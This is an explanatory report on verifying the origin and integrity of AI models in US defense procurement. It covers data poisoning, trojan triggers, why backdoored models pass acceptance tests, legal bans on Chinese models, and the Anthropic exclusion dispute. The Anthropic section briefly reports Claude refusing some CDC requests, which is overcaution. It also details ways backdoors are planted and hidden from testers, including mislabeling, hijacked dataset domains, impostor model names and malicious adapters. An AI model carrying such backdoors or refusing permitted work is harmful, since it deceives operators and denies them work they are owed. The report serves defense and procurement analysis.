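# Checking the origin and integrity of AI models and training data in defense procurement

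## How models and data reach a military buyer

Assuring the parts of an AI system means finding out where a model or dataset came from, whether anyone has tampered with it, and whether it does its job. Armed forces have more of this work to do as they build more AI systems from parts made by others. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, announced agreements with eight technology firms to run their AI on its classified networks. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described the use of open-source suppliers as "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreement with the chipmaker NVIDIA, one of the eight, covers its freely downloadable Nemotron models, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried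 by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

### Weights, training and labels

An AI model is a large mathematical function. The numbers inside it, known as weights or parameters, determine how it turns an input into an output, and training is the process of finding those numbers from examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard formula for a model that classifies images. The training set holds $S$ images $x_i$, each with a label $z_i$, the answer that a person has marked as correct. Training searches for the weights $\Theta$ that make this sum as small as possible:

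$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, z_i\right)$$

Here $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ is the model's answer for an image, and $\mathcal{L}$, the loss, measures how far that answer is from the label. The formula has no term for whether the label is correct, so if enough pictures of tanks are labeled "truck", training produces weights that make the model classify tanks as trucks.

Pretraining, the first and most expensive round of training, can take weeks on many processors. Few buyers can afford it, so most take a model that someone else has pretrained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own task. According to Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning an image model takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. The pretrained model is often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it, though usually without access to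 its training data. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which it was built.

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as an attacker wishes. It can create a backdoor (or trojan), a hidden behavior that occurs only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program on detecting backdoors. The program's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but has a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

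### Two invented systems

Suppose an army wants a vehicle detector, software that finds vehicles in drone video and marks each one as a tank, a truck or a civilian car. Its contractor downloads a vision model that already recognizes everyday objects and buys aerial imagery from a commercial supplier. An outside firm draws boxes around the vehicles and labels them by type. The contractor then adds battlefield footage, some of it from an ally.

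The same army also wants a language model to help headquarters staff summarize reports, draft orders and look up regulations on a network with no connection to the internet. The contractor takes an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on the army's own documents and installs it. Staff tools of this kind are already common. GenAI.mil, the DoD's generative AI platform for unclassified work, had over 1.3 million users after five months, according to a DoD press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, a vendor announcement, describes a similar plan by the software company Palantir to run Nemotron models for US agencies on systems cut off from unsecured networks.

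### From collection to update

Engineers divide a model's life in different ways. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists more than a dozen stages and then groups them into five. For a buyer, it is useful to start a new stage wherever new people gain access to the model or its data. This gives seven stages: data collection, labeling, pretraining, public hosting, fine-tuning by a contractor, delivery, and update.

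More people can alter the data during collection than at any other stage. Website owners, photographers, imagery vendors and allied units all supply material for the vehicle detector or the vision model underneath it, and any of them can change a picture before the contractor sees it. Someone else can also gain control of part of a dataset after it is finished. Large public datasets are often split across many servers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the IARPA program, recounts a 2023 warning by the security researcher Will Pearce that these servers' domain names sometimes expire. Whoever buys an expired name controls that piece of the dataset, and developers who still trust the address keep downloading from it.

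Labelers set the answer that the model is trained to give for each image. The vehicle detector's labelers work for a firm that has no contract with the army, and their supervisors and the labeling software's administrators have the same access to the labels. Any of them could do harm without editing an image. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, in which an attacker picks a naturally occurring feature, such as a red car, and mislabels a small fraction of the images that show it. Careless workers also produce wrong labels, and a single wrong label looks the same in the file whether it was deliberate or a mistake. The staff assistant also has labelers, who write or rate the answers its maker uses to train it to follow instructions.

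Pretraining happens inside the company or laboratory that makes the base model, and the buyer usually sees less of this stage than of any other. Staff, intruders, and cloud provider employees with enough access can all alter the data, the training code, the weights or the design of the network. Reese and colleagues cite a Chinese press report, relayed by Reuters, that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by manipulating code. This remains an allegation with little public detail, but if true, it shows that sabotaging training does not require a state service.

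The maker then publishes the weights, typically on Hugging Face, the main public host for open models. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025. An account holder can replace the account's files at any time, and so can anyone who takes over the account or the host. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the company's production systems, but by 16 July the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Third parties also republish other people's models, so a contractor may download a copy from someone who neither made the model nor works for the contractor. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes an August 2026 report from the host that ranks Unsloth, a community account, as the third-largest source of models that others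 build on. Unsloth publishes builds that are easier to fine-tune and "quantized" builds, which store weights with less precision to save memory.

During fine-tuning, the contractor's engineers have full control over the weights, and they add further components. The network equipment maker Cisco (2025) includes malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and backdoors in merged models (which combine the weights of several others) in its list of supply-chain threats. Attackers can also compromise the software tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance co-signed by the US National Security Agency and the British National Cyber Security Centre, mentions a published AI library that attackers compromised in 2024 so that installing it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

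A contractor's fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor already in the model. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a classifier for US traffic signs and then retrained it to recognize Swedish ones. The retrained model performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a class of attack in which fine-tuning by the downstream user, here the contractor, activates the hidden behavior. The Australian guidance recommends fine-tuning as one way to disrupt some poisoning and embedded malware, and that limited claim is fair.

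The contractor delivers the files to the army, which for the staff assistant means moving them into a closed network. Anyone who handles the transfer can substitute a file or send an outdated version. Large models are delivered in several pieces, and Cisco lists tampering with a single piece as a separate threat. The files can also carry ordinary malicious code. According to the Australian guidance, some formats for saving a model allow an attacker to add instructions that run when a user loads it, before the model has answered any questions.

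An update repeats all the earlier stages. The maker releases a new version, the labeling firm sends a new batch, and the contractor fine-tunes the model again. Approval of last year's files is little evidence that the new ones are sound. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organizations to verify and test every version before they approve it. Updates to the vehicle detector also bring in new footage from the front, and an opposing army that expects its vehicles to appear in that footage can choose how they look.

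### Origin, integrity and behavior

At each stage, a buyer can ask where an item came from, whether someone altered it without authorization, and whether it behaves well. An item's provenance is the documented record of its origin and history, and its integrity is its freedom from unauthorized change. In practice, people treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, often because the evidence for the first is easy to get.

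The contractor downloads the staff assistant's base model and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The hash matches the one on the download page, which shows that the file did not change on the way. According to the Australian guidance, such a check "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover modifications made before publication. The check also doesn't show whether the page belongs to the real developer. In a demonstration known as PoisonGPT, which Reese and colleagues cite, researchers showed how a look-alike name could trick users into downloading a tampered model. If the impostor posted a hash of the tampered file, the contractor's check would still find a match.

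A model with a known origin and intact files can still be bad at its task. If a respectable laboratory trained the detector's vision model on street-level photographs, the model may miss tanks seen from above in snow, even though nobody tampered with the model or its data.

A model's good behavior does not show where it came from. The staff assistant might summarize reports very well and still descend from a model whose maker the army is not allowed to use. Its name may give no hint, since whoever publishes a derivative can choose what to call it. The Chinese company Alibaba puts the number of derivatives of its Qwen model family at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), while a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 on Hugging Face's site. Even the lower figure is far more than a procurement office could trace by hand.

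In the remaining case, a well-known maker built the model and it has excellent test scores, but someone altered its weights before it reached the buyer. Buyers find this case the hardest to accept because they expect testing to reveal the change.

### Why a backdoored model passes its acceptance test

Gu and colleagues formalize the usual test. The buyer keeps back a set of labeled examples, $D_{valid}$, that the trainer never sees, and measures the accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ of the delivered model on it. The buyer accepts the model if

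$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^{*}$$

where $\Theta'$ stands for the delivered weights and $a^{*}$ for the accuracy that the buyer requires. Keeping the examples secret protects against a trainer who tunes the model to the test. It does not help against a backdoor, because the attacker's aim is a model that is accurate on every ordinary input, including ordinary inputs the attacker has never seen. In the traffic-sign experiments the backdoored model recognized triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. A buyer would take a difference of that size for normal variation between training runs.

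The attacker also has good reason to pick a trigger that the test set will not contain. According to IARPA's page, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the model's users will notice that something is wrong. As an invented example, suppose the vehicle detector's trigger is a painted mark that appears by chance in one video frame out of 100,000, and the army tests on 10,000 frames. The probability that none of them contains the mark is $(1 - 1/100{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. If one frame does contain it, and the detector is right on 95% of frames, the tester sees 501 errors where a clean model would have produced 500. A larger test set drawn from the same footage is more likely to include the mark, but it also produces more ordinary errors.

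A buyer who holds the weights may still be unable to find a backdoor. The network can have exactly the design the buyer specified, with the backdoor entirely in the values of its millions or billions of weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. For certain training methods, the result extends to a buyer who can inspect the weights and the training data. Both constructions are theoretical and require a dishonest trainer, but the second works even if the trainer must use a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data and controls only the random numbers used in training. A dishonest labeler or website owner cannot control those numbers and can change only the data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are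 Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that if a backdoor entered only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko states that access to the weights does not supply them. They tend to come from adversarial testing or from the investigation after an incident, and an army deciding whether to accept a delivery usually has neither to draw on.

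It is uncertain how often these attacks happen outside the laboratory. The Australian guidance cites joint government reporting that adversaries already poison training data, but poisoning does not always involve a hidden trigger. Spammers who gradually degrade a mail filter are also poisoning its data. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that trials of the IARPA program's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They also report that those methods work worst on the largest models. The trial results are therefore some reassurance about the vehicle detector's small vision model, but very little about the staff assistant.

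## Legal bars on AI from adversary countries

American law restricts military AI partly by who made it, so a model that passes every test can still be illegal for a defense contractor to use. A buyer therefore has to establish who made a model before inspecting any files.

The two most important laws are section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which bars the use of AI from certain developers, and section 805 of the act for fiscal year 2024, which bars contracts with companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. They do not cover all the same companies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the main target of section 1532 but is not on the Pentagon's list. Alibaba is on the list, but section 1532 does not currently bar its models.

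### What section 1532 bars now

The act became law in December 2025. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Contractors had the same 30 days to stop using covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. Both deadlines passed in January 2026.

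Covered AI means any AI developed by DeepSeek or by its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer. It also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High Flyer holds at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly. The act sets no minimum for funding, so if High Flyer puts money into a startup for a 5 percent stake, the startup's AI is covered. The 20 percent threshold matters mainly when High Flyer buys shares from an earlier investor, since that money never reaches the startup. The act also gives no formula for calculating an indirect stake. If High Flyer owns half of a fund that owns 30 percent of a startup, multiplying the two gives 15 percent, which is under the threshold, but counting the fund's whole holding gives 30 percent, which is over it. A contractor in doubt can ask the supplier for a signed statement of its owners and investors.

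The contractor ban applies to using covered AI to perform the contract, even if the contractor doesn't deliver that AI to the army. An engineer who writes code for the vehicle detector with a DeepSeek assistant is therefore using covered AI, even if the finished detector contains nothing from DeepSeek. The same company may use DeepSeek for its purely commercial products. It is less clear whether the ban covers subcontractors, because it applies to a contractor "under a contract with the Department of Defense", and the firm that labels the detector's images has no such contract. A careful prime contractor would therefore write the ban into its own agreement with the labeling firm.

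The Secretary can waive the ban case by case if a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security;
- mission-critical functions.

The Secretary must then take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the resulting risks. Even a military laboratory needs a waiver, presumably on the grounds of testing, to load DeepSeek's weights on a department computer and check them for backdoors.

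### The wider ban depends on the Secretary

Section 1532 also defines a much larger class, the "covered artificial intelligence company", which would include nearly every Chinese model developer. Any producer or provider of AI models or applications is covered if it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if the Secretary determines that it is subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries. It is also covered if it appears on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies or on the Consolidated Screening List, a US government compilation of parties under trade restrictions.

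But the act does not ban these companies' AI. It required the Secretary, within 30 days, to "consider issuing" guidance to remove AI made by a covered AI company "which the Secretary determines poses a risk to national security". Contractors must stop using that AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance.

Some summaries omit this condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1532 as already prohibiting systems from all four countries. AGORA's summary, which a second editor has yet to check, also does not distinguish between the two classes. A contractor relying on either could reject a model it may lawfully use.

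Searches in October 2026 found no such guidance. The department may have issued some without publishing it, so a contractor with a Chinese model in its system should ask the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) whether any exists and keep the written reply. The act gives contractors no grace period once guidance appears.

### No clause in the obvious place

Statutory bans usually reach contractors as clauses in their contracts. The standard clauses come from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Part 240 of the DFARS covers supply-chain security. In July 2026 the Department of Defense revised that part through a class deviation, a memo that changes procurement rules ahead of a formal amendment. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) implements six statutory provisions on Chinese military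 companies, but section 1532 is not among them, and the revised part prescribes no clause for it. Another part of the DFARS or a later memo could contain one.

Section 1532 binds contractors even without a contract clause, but they don't have the disclosure and reporting procedures that were later set up for Congress's earlier ban on Huawei equipment, section 889 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. *AI supply chain and security*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes that ban as the most notable earlier case of Congress using a defense act to remove a technology from the supply chain. Under section 889, bidders must state whether they will supply the banned equipment. The contracting officer may rely on a "no" unless there is an independent reason to doubt it, and a contractor that later finds such equipment reports it through a government website.

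The Huawei rules also apply only to equipment that is a "substantial or essential component" of a system or serves as critical technology in it. Section 1532 has no such threshold, so it covers even trivial uses of DeepSeek. Section 1532 is also harder to enforce, because anyone can download a DeepSeek model and publish a copy under another name, whereas a Huawei router usually has its maker's name on the case.

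### The list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish, every year through 2030, a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The June 2026 edition raised the total to 188 firms, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The additions included Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the search company Baidu.

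The Department of Defense lists companies for their ties to the Chinese state and publishes short reasons. According to its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises China's state-owned assets. The notice also classes Alibaba as a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian and defense industry, because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Baidu's entry gives the same two grounds in almost the same words. Tencent's entry is a single sentence about an indirect affiliation with the Chinese army. A listed company can submit evidence and ask the department to reconsider. The department removed ten entities from the previous list.

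Listing has had greater consequences since 30 June 2026, when the ban in section 805 took effect. Under the Department of Defense's rules, contracting officers must not award a contract to a Chinese military company operating in the United States or to an entity it controls. Earlier contracts may continue, and officers may extend them. From 30 June 2027, contractors must also stop making new purchases of products and services from these companies and must put the same restriction into every subcontract.

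A supplier that is not on the Pentagon's 1260H list can still be a Chinese military company under the DFARS. The definition also covers Chinese companies on the Commerce Department's export-control Entity List, companies on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial firms, the subsidiaries and affiliates of these companies, and any entity affiliated with the Chinese government or armed forces. A bidder that submits an offer thereby declares that it is none of these. DeepSeek could meet the definition without being on the 1260H list if the U.S. government established that it was affiliated with the Chinese government or armed forces.

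The direct and indirect bans both have an exception for components. The direct ban's definitions do not define "component", so it is unclear whether model weights inside a larger system qualify, though a contractor could reasonably argue that they do.

### The Alibaba lawsuit

Another restriction, 10 U.S.C. 4663, took effect on the same day in June 2026. It bars the department from awarding a contract to a company if that company, its parent or a subsidiary has a contract with a lobbyist for a firm on the 1260H list. A company is exempt if it made reasonable inquiries and concluded that its lobbyist had no such client. Lobbying firms that kept Alibaba as a client therefore risked losing their defense clients. More than two dozen registered lobbyists dropped Alibaba after it was listed, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*.

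Alibaba sued in federal court in California in June. It denied any military ties, asked the court to take it off the list, and argued that the lobbying rule violated its right to free speech. On 5 July, Judge Eumi K. Lee suspended the rule for Alibaba while she considered the matter. The Pentagon defended the rule but accepted a temporary arrangement.

The Department of Defense's July memo on the order leaves the ban on contracts with Alibaba in place, although its opening paragraph, read alone, would lift that ban too. In that paragraph, the department instructs contracting officers not to apply the DFARS definition of a Chinese military company to Alibaba on the basis of the 1260H list. In a later paragraph, it instructs them to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company "for all other purposes".

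On 26 October the judge replaced the temporary arrangement with a preliminary injunction. The government may not deny contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba, but Alibaba remains on the list, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The judge found that Alibaba was likely to win its free-speech claim. She declined to overturn the listing before examining the evidence behind it, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), also from Reuters. The case has so far changed nothing for a buyer considering Qwen.

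Courts do not always uphold these listings. The Pentagon had placed the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list, under an order that barred American investment, but a federal judge blocked the restrictions in 2021. He called the designation "arbitrary and capricious", according to The Verge's *Judge blocks US restrictions against Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi*.

### Intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and allies

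Section 6604 of the 2026 act instructs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Freshfields adds that the restrictions cover contractors working for intelligence agencies. Some of those agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are part of the DoD, so their contractors must check both provisions.

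Civilian agencies have a separate ban. In the summer of 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, using a law on excluding suppliers as supply-chain risks. It made the order public in October. The order does not apply to the DoD, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. But it is broader than section 1532 in one respect, because it also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek", according to an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The same software may therefore be lawful for the army to keep but not for the Treasury.

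Several friendly governments acted earlier. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems at the start of 2025, and the Czech government did so that July. An American waiver does not bind an ally, so a contractor on a multinational program has to check each partner's rules.

### Four models

If the army using the staff assistant is American, section 1532 forbids the contractor from installing DeepSeek's own weights, even on a closed network where no data can reach China. The act defines the banned AI by who developed it and makes no exception for a model that runs offline. The ban still applies if the contractor gets the weights from an American account, because republishing a model in a smaller file format does not count as developing it.

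DeepSeek and High Flyer did not develop Alibaba's Qwen, so it is not covered AI unless High Flyer turns out to have a qualifying tie to Alibaba. Alibaba is a covered AI company because it is on the 1260H list, but that has no effect on contractors until the Secretary issues guidance. Section 805 bars the DoD from hiring Alibaba and will bar contractors from buying its cloud services under new contracts from mid-2027. Downloading free weights does not obviously involve a purchase, and the exception for components may also apply. On this reading, an American contractor may use Qwen today unless its contract forbids it. The business risk is still considerable, because new guidance could force the contractor to replace the model immediately in the middle of a project.

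The legal status of an American company's fine-tune of a Chinese model depends mainly on the base model. A fine-tune of Qwen has the same status as Qwen itself. If the base is a DeepSeek model, the company might argue that it, and not DeepSeek, developed the finished product. That argument is weak when the fine-tuning consists of an adapter, because DeepSeek's original weights remain in place and account for most of the model's capability. It is somewhat stronger after heavy retraining. The act also covers "successor artificial intelligence" but does not define the term, and the grammar of the sentence suggests that it means later models from DeepSeek itself. Given the consequences of being wrong, a contractor should treat any fine-tune of DeepSeek as covered until the department advises otherwise in writing.

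In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, that it had fine-tuned on its own model's answers. Because DeepSeek did the final training, the safer reading is that these versions are covered, even though a buyer who sees "Llama" in the name might assume they are American.

The distilled model is the most uncertain of the four cases. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. If an American laboratory trains a model from scratch on DeepSeek's answers, the result contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and the laboratory is the developer in the ordinary sense. Section 1532 has no provision on training data, so the model is probably not covered. The civilian order's wording, "developed using DeepSeek", fits such a model much better. If a defense contractor queries DeepSeek to produce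 training examples during the contract, the querying is a forbidden use whether or not the finished model is covered. A buyer may never find out that a model was distilled from DeepSeek, because the developer may not disclose its training data and technical tests of lineage have limits.

### Origin as a guide to risk

Critics can challenge the government's stated reasons for these bans. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, the DHS order notes that DeepSeek collects users' personal information and stores data in China, where the Chinese government can demand it from companies. These are good reasons not to enter military plans on DeepSeek's website, but they hardly apply to downloaded weights on a network with no outside connection. CyberScoop also observes that some of the privacy concerns would apply to American models. The order does warn of malware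 and other vulnerabilities, but the evidence BOL News reports for this is research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software from the weights.

The 1260H list has even less to do with a model's properties. A company's indirect affiliation with a ministry is poor evidence that someone has tampered with its weights, though it may be a good reason not to enrich the company. The bans also miss much of the danger. A model still counts as American if a foreign intelligence service posted poisoned web pages that the American developer scraped, or bribed a labeler in a friendly country.

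The best defense of these bars is that a buyer often has no better evidence than a model's origin. Acceptance tests can miss a backdoor, so the buyer must partly trust whoever trained the model, and a company under the authority of a likely wartime opponent is hard to trust. The opponent has a motive to plant a backdoor and may have the power to compel the company's help, while an American court or inspector has little power over the company. Neither the 1260H notice nor the press accounts of the DHS order cite a backdoor found in a Chinese model's weights. That is weak reassurance, because detection is unreliable and an attacker might save a backdoor for a war.

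Bans by origin are also easy to apply. A procurement office can check a developer's name against section 1532 in minutes, while a search for backdoors requires specialists and may be inconclusive. But the bans deny the office some capable free models, and honest contractors bear most of the burden because a dishonest one can hide a model's origin by renaming a file.

On balance, the case for a ban is stronger for the staff assistant than for the vehicle detector. The assistant's large language model is harder to check for backdoors, and because it drafts orders, an attacker could use it to do harm in many ways. Testing reveals more about the detector's small vision model, so its maker's nationality matters less. Section 1532 bars a small vision model from DeepSeek just as it bars a large language model.

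## Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk

The bans on Chinese AI cover classes of companies that Congress described. The Department of Defense can also exclude an individual supplier, from any country, if it finds that buying from them creates a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 it excluded Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use them. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other, and the exclusion remains in force.

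### The Pentagon's own power

The Pentagon's own power to exclude a supplier comes from section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The text now in force, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. The definition covers every stage from design to maintenance. A backdoor that an opposing intelligence service got into the vehicle detector's base model would fit the definition well.

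The power applies only to national security systems and to information technology bought for inclusion in them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), national security systems include those used for intelligence, for command and control of forces, and as an integral part of a weapon. The vehicle detector and the staff assistant would probably both qualify. The Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, can take three kinds of action:

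- exclude a source that fails qualification standards written to reduce supply-chain risk;
- exclude a source whose proposal does not get an acceptable rating on supply-chain risk;
- refuse consent to a subcontract with a particular source, or direct a contractor to leave that source out.

The department can take each action only in a procurement whose terms already address supply-chain risk, for example through a contract clause. The standard clause, DFARS 252.239-7018, requires the contractor to mitigate such risk in what it supplies. These actions work better against a conventional vendor than against the publisher of an open-weight model. A company that publishes free weights is neither a bidder nor a subcontractor, so the department would have to act against the contractor that uses them, for instance by rating its proposal poorly.

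Before acting, the official must consult procurement staff and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The official must also notify Congress, summarize the risk assessment, and explain which less intrusive measures the department considered and why it rejected them. For an AI model, one such measure might be independent testing of every new version. Until December 2024, the law also required a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on an intelligence assessment. Congress replaced that step with consultation, but according to the California court, the DFARS still requires a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

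An excluded company can usually go to court. The statute blocks lawsuits and bid protests (formal challenges to a contract award) only if the official has also decided to limit disclosure of the reasons. To do that, the official must make a separate written finding that disclosure would be more dangerous than secrecy.

### A wider power for the whole government

Any agency head, including the Secretary of Defense, can instead use section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table compares the two laws. The sources for its right-hand column are the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and Hickey (2026), *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

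| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Secretary of Defense and the three service secretaries | Head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Internal step | Consultation with procurement or other officials | Joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
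| Urgent cases | No exception | The agency may act before completing the usual steps |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit, unless the official limits disclosure | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days of notice |

### The dispute over Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for two years the department did not treat those limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

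That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree and said the department would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

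President Trump and Hegseth announced the exclusion the next day in social media posts, neither of which cited a statute. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, as worded, included business unrelated to defense.

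On 3 March Hegseth issued determinations under both laws. The section 3252 determination excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. The section 4713 determination relied on the exception for urgent cases. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March, challenging the section 4713 determination in the D.C. Circuit and the other actions in California.

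### The government's argument

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who had led the negotiations, set out the government's written reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its limits. The department would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

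In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It relied instead on the narrower claim that Anthropic, which trains every new version, could build unwanted behavior into the next one, and that the department might not find it because AI models are so hard to inspect.

The government also gave reasons for distrusting Anthropic in particular. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael's memo added that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during the talks.

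Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor supplies an essential military system and also "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

### Anthropic's argument

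In response to the technical claim, Anthropic said that once the department has installed Claude, the company has no access to it and cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

Anthropic also disputed the grounds for distrust. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation, and had offered several times to help the department move to another vendor. He defended the two limits partly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of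 surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote these statutes to stop hostile acts, and that an open disagreement over contract terms is not a hostile act. It also said the department had punished it for its public statements without first giving it a chance to respond. The department's own conduct supported the charge of retaliation. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

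The government was right about the limits of testing, and the California court relied on the department's tests more than the research on backdoors justifies. But the same limits apply to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case therefore depended on distrust of Anthropic specifically, and the evidence for that distrust was weak. A company that planned to sabotage its customer would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet about its objections.

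### Two courts disagree

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an adversary. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no basis in the statute. The department admitted procedural errors, and its record did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

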